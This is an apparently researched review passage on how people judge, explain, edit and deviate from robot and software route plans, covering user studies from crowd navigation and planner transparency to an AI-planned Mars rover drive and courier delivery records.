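| Choice | Expected risk | Worst 10% | Prospect theory |
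|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing 100, or a certain loss of 7 | Gamble (5 against 7) | Certain loss (50 against 7) | Certain loss (6.4 against 5.5) |
| 90% chance of losing 100, or a certain loss of 85 | Certain loss (90 against 85) | Certain loss (100 against 85) | Gamble (45 against 50) |

Someone whose choices fit prospect theory would take a detour to avoid a small chance of trouble, but might continue through a crowd when trouble is likely and the detour is nearly as bad. Neither of the other models predicts both choices.

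In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared the models with the choices of 82 people, mostly engineering students or graduates in their twenties. In an online task set during the COVID-19 pandemic, participants imagined shopping for a delivery service and picked one of three routes to the milk. The fastest took 5 minutes and passed two or three sick people, the slowest took 20 minutes and passed at most one, and the third was in between. Over nine trials, the researchers varied how sick the people along the routes were and how likely they were to cough on the shopper.

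Nobody's choices matched the expected risk model on every trial. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, people's choices differed by an average of about 0.4 from the expected risk model, 0.3 from the conditional value at risk model and 0.2 from the prospect theory model.

Prospect theory's advantage comes partly from how the models were scored. The theory can reproduce expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive choices, so the researchers scored it on whichever of the three patterns came closest to each person's choices. They scored conditional value at risk on the closer of two patterns and expected risk on only one, so prospect theory could not come last. On its own, the risk-insensitive pattern fitted about as well as the risk-averse one. The study is good evidence that people differ and that expected risk describes them badly, but weaker evidence for prospect theory specifically.

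Here too, people's descriptions of themselves predicted their choices poorly. Their scores on a standard questionnaire about taking risks were not significantly related to the routes they chose. They also reported giving risk more weight than time, by 59% to 41% on average, yet they tended to choose the faster, riskier routes. A planner that asked users how cautious they are and weighted risk and time accordingly might well misjudge which routes they prefer. However, these trips were imaginary, and people may choose differently when someone is actually coughing.

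### When people learn that a robot will give way

A person who meets the same robot every day can learn to take advantage of it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 people at a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. An automated car started ahead of the participant and tried to merge into their lane, and it succeeded if the participant let it in. Each person faced 20 merge attempts with each of three controllers.

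The three controllers estimate how strongly the driver expects the car to give way, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will yield). The first controller behaves predictably and accommodates the driver, which moves the estimate towards 1. The second tries to keep the driver uncertain about what it will do, with a slight bias towards seeming assertive. The third, BAIT's adaptive version, switches between the two. It becomes unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when the estimate rises above 0.7, and returns to predictable behaviour once neither condition holds.

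People did exploit the yielding car, advancing further in their lane as the merges went on. They gave more ground to the other two. The adaptive car held drivers back significantly more than the yielding one, and did not differ significantly from the unpredictable one. The ratings were less favourable to it (medians on a seven-point scale):

| Rating | Yielding | Adaptive | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
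| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Participants could also anticipate the yielding car better than the adaptive one, with medians of 6 and 4. Mun and colleagues present the adaptive car as a way to keep influence while preserving trust. Participants trusted it significantly more than the unpredictable car, but their median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale, and they felt just as tense with both. Their distrust may have been reasonable, since the adaptive car was sometimes unpredictable by design.

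An alternative is a car that is assertive but predictable. In simulation, such a car held drivers back no better than the yielding car did. But the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive when sure of it, so this result largely follows from the setup. Real drivers might give way to a car that always merges firmly in the same way, but the participants never encountered one.

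Pedestrians can also exploit a cautious robot. At the start of one cafeteria run, a diner came over to inspect Trautman's robot. The planner detected an imminent collision, stopped the robot's forward motion and turned it on the spot to look for a clear path. The diner realized this and kept moving to stay in front of it, which Trautman's team came to call the "robot dance". The diner could hold the robot in place for as long as they kept this up, and a planner that expects people to cooperate has no good way to handle someone who refuses.

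Trautman points out that when a robot simply stops, people can't tell whether it has switched off or is waiting for them. Turning in place at least showed that the robot was still trying to get through, which may encourage someone to step aside. Some researchers have the robot ask for help. *Towards robots that seamlessly navigate around people* (2023) describes work in which a robot gets unstuck with a bystander's help, and a method for tailoring such requests to the situation and the person. Help from one bystander could be more useful to a stuck robot than a better prediction of how the whole crowd will move.

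## Does showing how a route was found help people judge it?

Unlike most bystanders, a supervisor or operator can often check the route on a screen before the robot sets off, and the designer has to decide what else to display. Transparency is how far a system lets its user see what it is doing and why. A planner's display can show:

- the route itself, drawn on a map;
- the reasons for preferring it to another route, such as a lower cost or a blocked passage;
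- the search that found it, including the routes the planner explored and dropped.

In the earlier example, a planner that adds 0.5 for each steep cell picks route A, with a total of 7.5, over the flat route B, with a total of 8. The map shows the user that A climbs a slope. The reasons show that the planner treats a steep cell as only half a cell of extra distance, which the user may think is far too little. A replay of the search would show the planner correctly finding the route with the lowest total, so the user could watch all of it and still not realize that the weight for steep cells was wrong.

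### Watching the planner search

Zou and Borst tested what people learn from seeing how an algorithm searches for a route. Their participants were 40 staff and students at TU Delft, a Dutch university, who had no in-depth knowledge of pathfinding algorithms. Half of them studied Theta*, a variant of A* whose routes can turn at any angle. The other half studied Informed RRT*, a version of RRT* that finds a first route and then samples only where a shorter one could lie.

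The researchers designed six levels of transparency, each adding to the one before. They left Level 0 out of the experiment because some people in the pilot tests ran out of time. At each of the other levels, participants could add or remove obstacles and watch the route change. They answered the same eight questions at each level, such as whether the planner would always find the same path and what its main disadvantage was. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

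| Level | What the display adds | Theta*: correct answers (confidence) | Informed RRT*: correct answers (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finished route | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1 | The limits of the search area | 32% (59) | 47% (57) |
| 2 | The grid or the sampled points | 42% (63) | 53% (62) |
| 3 | The explored points, with the cost of a route through any of them | 44% (66) | 57% (65) |
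| 4 | The search tree | 49% (70) | 61% (70) |
| 5 | An animation of the search | 54% (75) | 63% (73) |

Scores and confidence both rose with each level. For Theta*, people scored significantly better at Levels 4 and 5 than at Level 1, and for Informed RRT* they did so only at Level 5. The Theta* group started at about 31%, the average expected from guessing, and ended well above it. However, everyone saw the levels in the same order and had more practice by the end, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from practice.

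Some of the added information confused people. Theta* routes don't have to follow the edges of the grid, so when Level 2 showed the grid, the route did not seem to fit it. With Informed RRT*, some participants were puzzled that the sampled points and the points in the tree did not all coincide. The display also drew each Theta* search point as a whole grid cell, which made several people think the planner was exploring regions. At Levels 4 and 5, this led some of them to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

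People also became more confident as the levels went up, whether their answers were right or wrong. They were generally surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones. But confidence increased more markedly than the number of correct answers, and Zou and Borst saw signs of overconfidence, especially with Theta*.

### Why was the random planner easier to follow?

The Informed RRT* group scored significantly higher than the Theta* group, although Zou and Borst had expected Theta* to be easier to understand because it is orderly and always gives the same result. They suggest that random sampling is easy to recognize because new points appear on the screen with every run. Theta* always expands the point with the lowest estimated total cost, which can be across the map from the last one. Some participants saw it jump around the map and concluded that Theta* was the random planner.

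This explanation is plausible, but the gap between the groups was widest at Level 1, before the display showed any sampled points. The quiz may also have been easier to answer for Informed RRT*. One question was whether the planner always finds the same path, and for a random planner, a single rerun that gives a different path settles it. Another was whether the planner always finds the shortest possible path. Informed RRT* often returned a visibly longer one, while Theta* came so close to the shortest that its error was hard to see. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sampling planners are easier to understand in general.

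The study also tested only whether people understood the algorithm, and nobody had to accept or reject a route. Zou and Borst reason that people who understand the process should also understand its output. This seems reasonable when the only cost is distance, as it was here, and participants rated the cost values as the least useful part of the display. When costs include risk or fuel, a user also needs to know how they are weighted, and the researchers expect cost values to matter more.

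### What does it cost to show the search?

Planners normally keep only the latest version of the search tree. To show the whole search, a program has to save or reconstruct the earlier versions. Zou and Borst measured the delay this causes on about 230,000 planning problems, using maps from computer games, city street maps and grids with random obstacles.

Saving the full tree at every step slowed A* much more than basic RRT. For A*, the extra time averaged 15 to 69 times the original planning time, depending on the set of maps. For basic RRT, it was 33% to 44% of the original planning time, partly because RRT does more work to build each branch, so saving the branch adds relatively little.

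A faster method records only the new branches at each step, which added 17% to 25% to the planning time for A* and less than 4% for RRT. The program can rebuild the trees after delivering the route. For A*, rebuilding all of them still took about 7 to 30 times the original planning time, but the program can do this in the background or only when a user asks.

Zou and Borst consider Level 4 a good compromise because it needs only the final tree and people can take it in at a glance. They also note that air traffic controllers under heavy time pressure may prefer to see no workings.

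### What do experts want explained?

Brandão and colleagues' survey of 29 motion-planning specialists gives a wider view of what might need explaining. From the answers, the researchers drew up five kinds of question:

- Why did the planner fail?
- Why did it choose this motion and not another?
- Why did it take so long?
- Why isn't the cost lower?
- Why do two constraints conflict?

Specialists who described the causes of failures and odd routes mostly talked about the planning method. When the researchers asked which explanations would be useful, the answers were more often about the problem itself, such as an object being too far away or a space being cluttered. Many also wanted to see the trouble spot in a picture. Seven of the 29 said an explanation should help the user act, for instance by suggesting how to change the problem so that the planner succeeds.

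The specialists usually looked for a cause by changing something and running the planner again. If removing a speed limit produces a route, the speed limit was part of the problem. Changing the time budget or the cost weights can also test other possible causes.

Participants also criticized four sample explanations. One attributed an unexpected path to a time limit that was too short. Three people objected that it should have included the reason the better path took longer to find, and one called running time "a symptom, not a cause". Another explanation attributed a failure to the planner's starting guess and included a different guess that worked. Most of its critics asked why the planner hadn't tried that guess itself.

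Most participants were academics who wanted help with debugging. The survey is a good guide to what can go wrong inside a planner, but a warehouse supervisor may have different questions.

### Why this route and not that one?

People tend to question a robot's plan when it differs from the one they expected, according to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026). Their questions are usually contrastive, meaning they compare what happened with an alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks why a vehicle took road A. The person really wants to know why it didn't take another route, and a useful answer might be that the other route would have taken longer.

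Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built a program that answers such questions. In one simulated example, a household robot has to grasp a handle, and the researchers play the part of the user:

1. The planner returns path A, which curves towards the handle.
2. The user asks why the robot doesn't approach from the front, and specifies path B by setting one position in front of the handle and another roughly grasping it.
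3. The program checks path B and finds that the robot would hit an object behind it.
4. The program looks for path C, a collision-free path that is cheap and stays near B. To do this, it minimizes the path's cost plus α times its squared distance from B, added up over the whole path. A larger α keeps C closer to what the user asked for.
5. The program compares the costs of A and C. A is cheaper, so it answers that B is not feasible and that A costs less than C, the nearest version that works.

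If C had scored better than the planner's path, the user would have found a better path than the planner did, and the program would have reported that the planner needed a starting guess closer to C. *CE-MRS* (2024), which applies contrastive explanation to teams of robots, explicitly states that an explanation should either justify the plan or help the user correct it.

"A costs less" explains little on its own. When the specialists in the survey saw this answer for the same handle problem, they wanted to know the trade-off, for example that turning the robot's base costs less than moving it. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) explain a route by working out what would have to change on the map for the user's route to become the best one. In the example with the steep cells, B would be the best route if it were one cell shorter, because its cost would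 fall from 8 to 7. Their user study found these explanations more satisfying than a plain comparison of costs, and better at improving people's understanding of the problem. *Why did my robot choose this path?* uses a similar method for off-road robots, with explanations based on terrain and changes in elevation.

The same approach could reveal a weight that users dispute. If the program shows that it would choose B once each steep cell added more than 2/3, a user who has seen a robot tip over can argue that steep cells should add more than that. Comparing 7.5 with 8 alone hides this weight because the comparison already includes the planner's value for steepness. Neither answer would reveal a landslide missing from the map.

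### Explaining why the planner found no route

A planner that fails often returns only an error message. In another example from Brandão and colleagues, a robot could not reach a water tap. Their program solved the problem again with different combinations of constraints, looking for a solution that nearly met the original constraints and still avoided collisions. It reported that the planner would succeed if the speed limit were removed and the target were moved 0.15 metres.

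Trying every combination of constraints soon becomes impractical. Three constraints can be switched on and off in 8 ways, but 20 can be switched in more than a million. *A Fast Method for Explanations of Failures in Optimization-Based Robot Motion Planning* (2022) adapts a diagnostic algorithm called FastDiag, which finds one preferred minimal set of constraints responsible for a failure. Its running time grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. There may be several valid sets, though, and two of the surveyed specialists asked how many a user should see.

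Such explanations give people something to do, such as moving the target, so they could well improve performance. The direct evidence is limited. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) reports that a study found "significant improvements in trust and task performance" when a robot explained its planning errors. It gives no sample size, design or results, and for the method it cites the FastDiag paper, whose abstract mentions only experiments on computing speed.

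EASIER's *Conduction of the first user study* describes a navigation experiment with 39 people, mostly students, but the experiment took place in November 2022, after the claim had appeared. The study behind the claim may exist, but without its details the claim should carry little weight.

A later paper from the same group, *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors in Robot Navigation* (Eder, Konczol and colleagues, 2024), compared six types of explanation on measures including trust, satisfaction and situation awareness. Explanations that named the constraint responsible generally rated highly on every measure, while apologies did poorly on all of them.

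### Robots that explain themselves aloud

Language models make it easy for a robot to describe what it is doing as it moves. In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) had 30 students and faculty members watch a mobile robot that described what its camera saw and then announced a change of route. Afterwards, 73% agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 67% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. Although the participants only watched the robot, 70% felt more in control.

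The spoken explanations came from a language model that had no information about the planned route or its cost. The model received a caption of the camera image and a summary of a heat map showing which parts of the image stood out. Its instructions were to finish with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice", so a sentence could match the robot's next move only by luck or because the scene made the move obvious. The system also took about 20 seconds on average to produce an explanation, while the autonomous runs lasted about 23 seconds.

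Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, did give the language model the planned route. A four-legged robot guide dog led 12 people along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced comments of up to eight words in three versions:

- obstacles only, every 3 seconds;
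- obstacles and the planned route, every 3 seconds;
- obstacles and the planned route, every 2 seconds, using more camera frames.

Participants were most satisfied with the second version's explanations, rating them 3.74 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.30 for the first version and 3.26 for the third. Only the difference between the second and third versions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust averaged 3.81 with the second version and 3.49 with the third, but this difference was not significant after correction. Sighted participants found the more frequent comments excessive, but the two visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded.

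Both versions that used the planned route sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. One participant noticed a mismatch and became less satisfied. But both visually impaired participants said the robot's definite wording made them trust it more, and one said it "wasn't guessing". The wording came from a language model told to be brief, so it didn't show how reliable the information was.

The object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. A sample comment from the obstacles-only version ends with "Continue forward safely," but a person who can't see a wall has no way to tell that the detector missed it.

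Young and colleagues found a very strong correlation, 0.95, between people's satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the robot. But people rated both on the same questionnaire, and someone who rates generously would tend to rate both highly, so the correlation doesn't show that better explanations cause trust. The study also didn't test whether anyone understood the route or could tell a correct comment from a wrong one.

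### Understanding, trust and correct reliance

These studies variously measure understanding, trust and correct reliance. Understanding is knowing how the planner works or why it chose a route, and a quiz can test it. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. Correct reliance means accepting the planner's good routes and rejecting its bad ones, so a test of it must include some bad routes.

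Suppose a planner proposes 100 routes, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. The figures below are invented, but they show how a persuasive explanation could differ from an informative one:

| Explanation | Good routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6 | 74 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Informative | 72 | 3 | 89 |

People accept the most routes, 94 out of 100, with the persuasive explanation, and it would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire. It also leads to slightly more correct decisions than no explanation, because most of the routes are good. But people accept three times as many bad routes, and that harm would outweigh the benefit if a bad route means driving off a slope.

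Understanding how a planner works doesn't guarantee that people will rely on it correctly either. Someone who could pass the TU Delft quiz might still approve a route across a landslide, because knowing how Theta* searches doesn't reveal what is missing from its map. But an operator who has never heard of Theta* may know from experience that the map is out of date near the quarry. Better understanding can also rightly lower trust, for example when a user learns that a sampling planner struggles with narrow passages.

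A persuasive explanation can hide an error in two ways. It may accurately report a calculation that uses bad information, as when a planner chooses route A because its map lacks the landslide. Or it may sound reasonable but have little to do with the calculation, like the random rerouting phrases. Comparing the explanation with the planner's data would expose the second kind of error, but catching the first takes someone with independent knowledge of the ground.

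An experiment on correct reliance would include routes with known faults and record which ones people rejected, with and without an explanation. It would also need to count the good routes they rejected, since an explanation that made people suspicious of every route would also lead them to reject the faulty ones.

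## Do people and planners make better routes together?

A supervisor who rejects a planner's route may have to edit it or draw a better one by hand. In experiments, people have done best when they made only a few choices and the planner did most of the searching. Editing is riskier when the person relies on a wrong cost estimate.

### Drawing routes on the Moon

Cummings and colleagues tested their lunar software on 34 people, mostly graduate students. In this experiment, participants drew a route by placing waypoints, and the software calculated its cost but did not suggest routes. Participants could then edit the route or draw a new one, and watch the cost change. They had to find the lowest-cost route through a marked area as fast as they could, with a penalty for taking more than four minutes.

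All participants used the four cost functions in the same order: distance, walking time, metabolic cost and exploration cost, which combines energy use with the direction of the sunlight. The software's costs were accurate in these trials. In two further trials, one for time and one for exploration, the researchers degraded the software's cost models. They warned participants and showed them examples of how far the software's figures could be from the real costs.

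Final routes for the distance function averaged only 3% above the optimum. The table gives results for the two functions that participants used with both kinds of model.

| Cost function | Cost models | Final route's average excess over the cheapest | Average improvement from first route to final route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Accurate | 26% | 27% |
| Time | Degraded | 22% | 12% |
| Exploration | Accurate | 6.5% | 3% |
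| Exploration | Degraded | 10.5% | 1.5% |

After editing, most participants had a route at least as good as their first, even with degraded models. With accurate models, only 2% of final routes were worse. With degraded models, 18% of participants ended up with a worse time route, by an average of 17%, and 35% with a worse exploration route, by an average of 3%.

The degraded trials came last and reused earlier start and goal points on a rotated map, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from the degraded models. This could be why the time routes were no worse than with accurate models.

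About three-quarters of participants adjusted their first route, while the rest drew new ones to compare with it. Neither approach produced significantly lower-cost routes.

### Why was walking time so hard?

Cummings and colleagues had expected people to do worse with more complex cost functions, but people did worst with time, which depends only on distance and slope. The researchers suggest that the time function was "overly-salient", meaning that small edits caused large, eye-catching swings in the cost graph. In one example, a small change to a route altered its time by 26%, while a larger change to the same route altered its exploration cost by only 2.6%. The researchers think these swings led people to keep editing, which took time and did not reliably improve the route.

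This account fits the degraded trials, in which people generally couldn't tell when they had reached the best route, and some kept editing after they had. It fits the accurate trials less well, because editing there improved the routes scored on time by 27% on average and seldom made them worse. The remaining 26% excess therefore probably came from poor first attempts. A sensitive cost function also makes errors look bigger. Two routes may stray equally far from the best line on the map, but the one scored on time can have a much larger percentage error.

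Part of the explanation may be that participants, by their own account, generally looked for the shortest route, whichever map they were using. A short route can still be slow. A slope that slows an astronaut from 1.6 to 0.4 metres per second, roughly the range of speeds on the Apollo missions, quadruples the time per metre. By the published formula, the same slowdown raises the energy per metre by only about 29%, before counting the effort of the climb, because a slower walker burns less energy each second. A short route may therefore have been a better first guess for the energy-based functions than for time.

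### Maps that show the cost

The experiment also compared three maps. One group saw ordinary contour lines, another saw colours showing the cost of reaching the goal, and a third saw both. To make the coloured map, the program works outwards from the goal, calculating the lowest-cost route from every point. Yellow means a low remaining cost and purple a high one, so a flat spot far from the goal can be more purple than a steep spot nearby.

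The researchers hoped the colours would spare people some mental arithmetic, but the three groups did not differ significantly overall in the cost of their routes or the time they took. The two groups with colours improved significantly between the accurate and degraded time trials, while the group with only contours did not. This is weak evidence that the colours helped, since everyone had practised on the same problem by then.

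The map may also have been less useful because its colours showed the cost of reaching the goal, but participants had to pass through the marked area first. The colours gave no direct guidance for that part of the route.

Several people with the coloured map said they relied more on a graph of the route's elevation during the degraded trials. Checking the terrain was sensible because the costs were unreliable, but the researchers had told them so. An operator with an outdated map may not get that warning.

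### Letting the planner draw the route

An earlier experiment with the same software did include automatic routes. In *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, Marquez and Cummings (2008) had 27 people plan routes both manually, by placing every waypoint, and automatically, by choosing one point in the marked area. In the automatic method, the computer then drew a route from the start through that point to the goal, minimizing an objective function based on lighting. People could edit the route either way. The simpler version of the function used the sun's height and the slope of the ground, and the harder version added the direction of travel.

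| Measure | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Excess cost, simpler function | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| Excess cost, harder function | 15.5% | 0.25% |
| Average planning time | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Participants who answered at least 3 of 4 questions correctly | 81% | 41% |

The questions tested situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means for the task. For example, participants had to identify the sun's position or work out how the cost would change if the sun moved. This knowledge could help someone catch a planner's mistake, such as putting the sun in the wrong place.

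People seldom edited the automatic routes. They usually tried another point in the marked area and let the computer draw a new route. This made sense because the computer had already found the lowest-cost route to and from each point, so moving the other waypoints would normally only increase the cost. But this approach also gave people less practice at working out how slope and sunlight affected the cost.

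Everyone used the manual method first, so some of the improvement in speed and cost could come from practice. The questions also changed from trial to trial, and those in the automatic trials may have been harder. Marquez and Cummings see signs of automation bias in the results, but the automatic routes were good, so the experiment could not show whether people would have accepted a bad one.

The value of an automatic route also depends on how much time people have. Marquez and Cummings describe an experiment in which Johnson and colleagues gave people between 20 and 125 seconds to replan a route. A complete automatic suggestion helped most when people had less than 30 seconds, even though it was not the best possible route. Its advantage shrank as they got more time, and at around one minute they did worse with more automation.

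### Adjusting the planner's freedom

A user can also leave the details to the planner while controlling how much it decides. Lin and Goodrich (2015), in *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, tested this with simulated searches for missing people. A drone had 60 minutes to fly, and its planner had a map of how likely the person was to be in each place. With "sliding autonomy", participants planned the flight in stages:

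1. They could choose where the next part of the flight should end.
2. They moved a slider to set its length, such as 20 minutes.
3. The planner immediately showed a route intended to give the best chance of finding the person in that time.
4. They approved the route or changed their settings, then planned the remaining 40 minutes in the same way.

The planner has more freedom to choose which areas to cover when a stage is longer, and less when the endpoint is far away, because the drone has to spend part of its time getting there.

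The 26 participants, all college students, also planned flights by steering with the arrow keys and by joining standard search patterns, such as spirals. Lin and Goodrich scored each flight as a percentage of the best one that any participant had planned for the same search. The averages were 59% for steering, 73% for patterns and 95% for sliding autonomy. Participants rated sliding autonomy about as demanding as patterns and less demanding than steering.

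On its own, the planner scored 96% in the simpler search and 78% in a harder one, where vegetation made people hard to spot in some areas. Most participants beat those scores with sliding autonomy. But Lin and Goodrich also compared the participants' results with those of a slower, stronger planner, and with those of the original planner when a person gave it just one endpoint. For the last comparison, they used the best of three tries.

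| Comparison | Participants who beat it, simpler search | Participants who beat it, harder search |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner alone | 23 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| Stronger planner alone | 23 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Original planner with one endpoint | 2 of 26 | 4 of 26 |

The person and planner together beat either the person or the original planner alone, but the comparison favored the team. Participants could try several times, and only their best flight counted. They could also let the planner handle the whole flight to get a starting score, then try to improve on it, though fewer than half reported trying this.

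The planner also already had all the information used to score the routes. Participants had no extra clues about the missing person, so they helped by steering a fast but imperfect search towards better areas. A stronger planner can do much of that steering itself, as it did in the harder search, but it would still lack new information from the field, such as a ground team's discovery of a piece of clothing. Lin and Goodrich mention such a discovery as a reason for a searcher to set an endpoint, but their experiment did not include one.

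Most participants gave the planner several inputs, although one endpoint was often enough to produce an excellent flight. Some felt they were fighting the planner. They would set an endpoint in one region, and the planner would route most of the flight through other areas before ending in the region they chose. This route could be more efficient, and seeing its predicted coverage helped some people understand why.

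Every participant planned better flights with sliding autonomy than with patterns, but 69% preferred the patterns. Lin and Goodrich think the lack of an undo button may have made sliding autonomy less popular. People may also like a method that does what they expect, even if it finds worse routes.

### Guiding a planner that searches at random

Random planners such as RRT could be especially hard to work with, because a user can't easily predict how a change will affect the route. *Human-automation collaborative RRT for UAV mission path planning* (Caves, 2010) tested several ways for people to guide an RRT planner during drone missions with moving obstacles. Some of these made participants feel they were working harder. The results did not settle whether missions were faster with RRT than with planning by hand.

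Two years later, Griner's follow-up thesis, *Human-RRT collaboration in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle mission path planning*, compared three modes of planning in simulated missions. People clearly preferred some ways of guiding the planner to others. The mode with the preferred methods gave similar results to manual planning on most measures, while the mode with the least popular methods did significantly worse. Again, it was unclear whether RRT reduced mission time or mental effort. At least in these two projects, adding a person to a random planner did not clearly improve results, and a poor interface could harm them.

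Mehta, Ton and colleagues (2015), in *Human-assisted RRT for Path Planning in Urban Environments*, extended this work with a touchscreen planner for drones that fly along city streets. Ordinary RRT struggles there because buildings fill most of the map and many branches lead nowhere. Their version favours random points at intersections that it can reach in a straight line from the existing tree. The user can then guide the search in several ways:

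- A waypoint or required street makes the planner grow the tree towards that place.
- A line drawn on the map makes it pick points along the line, so that the route follows it within the drone's turning limits.
- A closed street or circular "no-grow" area makes it reject any new branch that would end there.
- A high risk rating for part of the map makes it grow fewer branches there, but does not rule the area out.

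These tools let people give the planner different kinds of information. Someone who knows a street is closed can mark it, and the planner will look for a way around it. Redrawing the route by hand would also avoid the street, but the planner might use it again the next time it replanned. A risk rating suits less certain information, such as a report that an area may be dangerous.

### An AI-planned drive on Mars

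Rover drivers have to make their changes before a drive, because the signal delay rules out steering from Earth. They normally examine images and terrain data, then set waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. *Learning to Drive on Mars* describes Perseverance's routes as the combined result of these decisions and the rover's onboard navigation software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the onboard system steers around obstacles between waypoints but can't plan very far ahead.

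In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the waypoint planning for the Perseverance rover to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to NASA, the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

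Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA says this checked that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way.

Anthropic also reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one place, the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Images from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than the model had. Sand can be a serious hazard to rovers, and Spirit has been stuck in it since 2009.

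NASA's account differs on two points. NASA says the route was made "without the input of human route planners" and does not mention any changes. It also says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, whereas Anthropic says the model lacked the ground-level images. The accounts may partly agree if NASA means only the first draft of the route. The difference over the images matters because, if Anthropic is right, the drivers improved the plan by using visual information that the model lacked.

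The drives show that this arrangement can work, but not how much the human changes helped. Perseverance did not drive the original route, so nobody knows whether that route would have caused trouble in the corridor. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, says JPL's engineers estimate that using the model could halve planning time. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) puts the rover's total distance by October 2026 at more than 45 kilometres. The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of that total.

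The drivers can also study the onboard system's choices after a drive. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows an animation of the paths the rover considered from moment to moment and the tracks its wheels followed. The drivers use the animation to understand why the rover chose a particular path, which could help them place waypoints on later drives.

### When is an edit likely to help?

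An edit can improve a route only if the planner searched badly, used the wrong weights or lacked information. In the search-and-rescue experiment, people made up for the planner's imperfect search. On Mars, the drivers seem to have had better information about the sand than the planner.

A display of the planner's own costs can be misleading when those costs are wrong. In the earlier choice between route A (6 cells, 3 of them steep) and route B (8 flat cells), suppose each steep cell should add 1 to the cost, but the software adds only 0.5.

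| Edit | Displayed cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change A to B | Rises from 7.5 to 8 | Falls from 9 to 8 |
| Change B to A | Falls from 8 to 7.5 | Rises from 8 to 9 |

When the displayed costs are wrong, an edit that improves the route can appear to make it worse, and vice versa. A user who knows that the slope is dangerous has a reason to accept a higher displayed cost. Someone who knows only that the software is unreliable does not know which way to correct it and may still follow the displayed cost. People in the degraded lunar trials were in roughly this position, because they had seen examples of the errors but had no accurate cost map.

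If a person knows a fact that the planner doesn't, such as a blocked street or a patch of soft sand, entering it into the planner will often be better than redrawing the whole route. Even without such a fact, trying an alternative route may show that the planner searched poorly.

None of these experiments gave people accurate information that the planner lacked and then measured how well they used it. The Mars corridor is a single real example, and nobody tested the alternative. Better evidence may come from people who know their routes well, such as delivery drivers, who often depart from planned routes.

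## Why do experienced people reject routes that would work?

A delivery driver who skips the next stop on a planned route may know that the customer is out until noon, prefer to finish the nearby streets first, distrust the software, or not understand why it would send the van across town. A log of rejected routes would look the same in all four cases. A driver who knows something the planner doesn't can find a better route, but the other three reasons can lead people to reject a route at least as good as their own.

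### Drivers who change the order of their stops

Li and Phillips studied a large soft drink company whose drivers in Mexico and the United States departed from the planned order in about three-quarters of deliveries. They could predict whether a driver would deviate with 71% accuracy in Mexico and 84% in the United States. Always guessing "deviates" would be right about three-quarters of the time overall, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Customers' ZIP codes were highly useful for the predictions, so something about particular places seems to matter. It could be parking or opening hours, which a planner ought to account for, or habit.

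Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, used records of 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. They did not know what navigation software the couriers had, so they calculated the quickest order of stops themselves. A courier's next stop matched that order 47% of the time overall. The match rate was 65% when a courier had two packages left, where chance would give 50%, and below 30% with 14 or more. The couriers may never have seen the quickest order, so these figures show how they prefer to arrange their stops, not how they respond to advice.

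They mostly preferred nearby stops. Distance influenced their choices more than travel time did, and they were more likely to choose a nearer stop than the optimal one once the optimal one was about 37% further away in both distance and time. Choosing the nearest stop can make the whole route longer. For example, a courier on a long straight road might have one stop 3 kilometres to the west and two to the east, at 2 and 10 kilometres. Always driving to the nearest remaining stop takes 20 kilometres because the courier doubles back twice, while going west first takes 16.

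The couriers' routes took a median of 54% longer than the best ones, according to the researchers' own travel-time model. The actual journeys also took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul infer that couriers don't know more about traffic than the model accounts for. That inference seems too quick, because the recorded times include handing over the package and any break shorter than two hours. Couriers may also know other things that the model leaves out, such as when an office has someone at the front desk. That knowledge would help them avoid failed deliveries, which the study did not measure.

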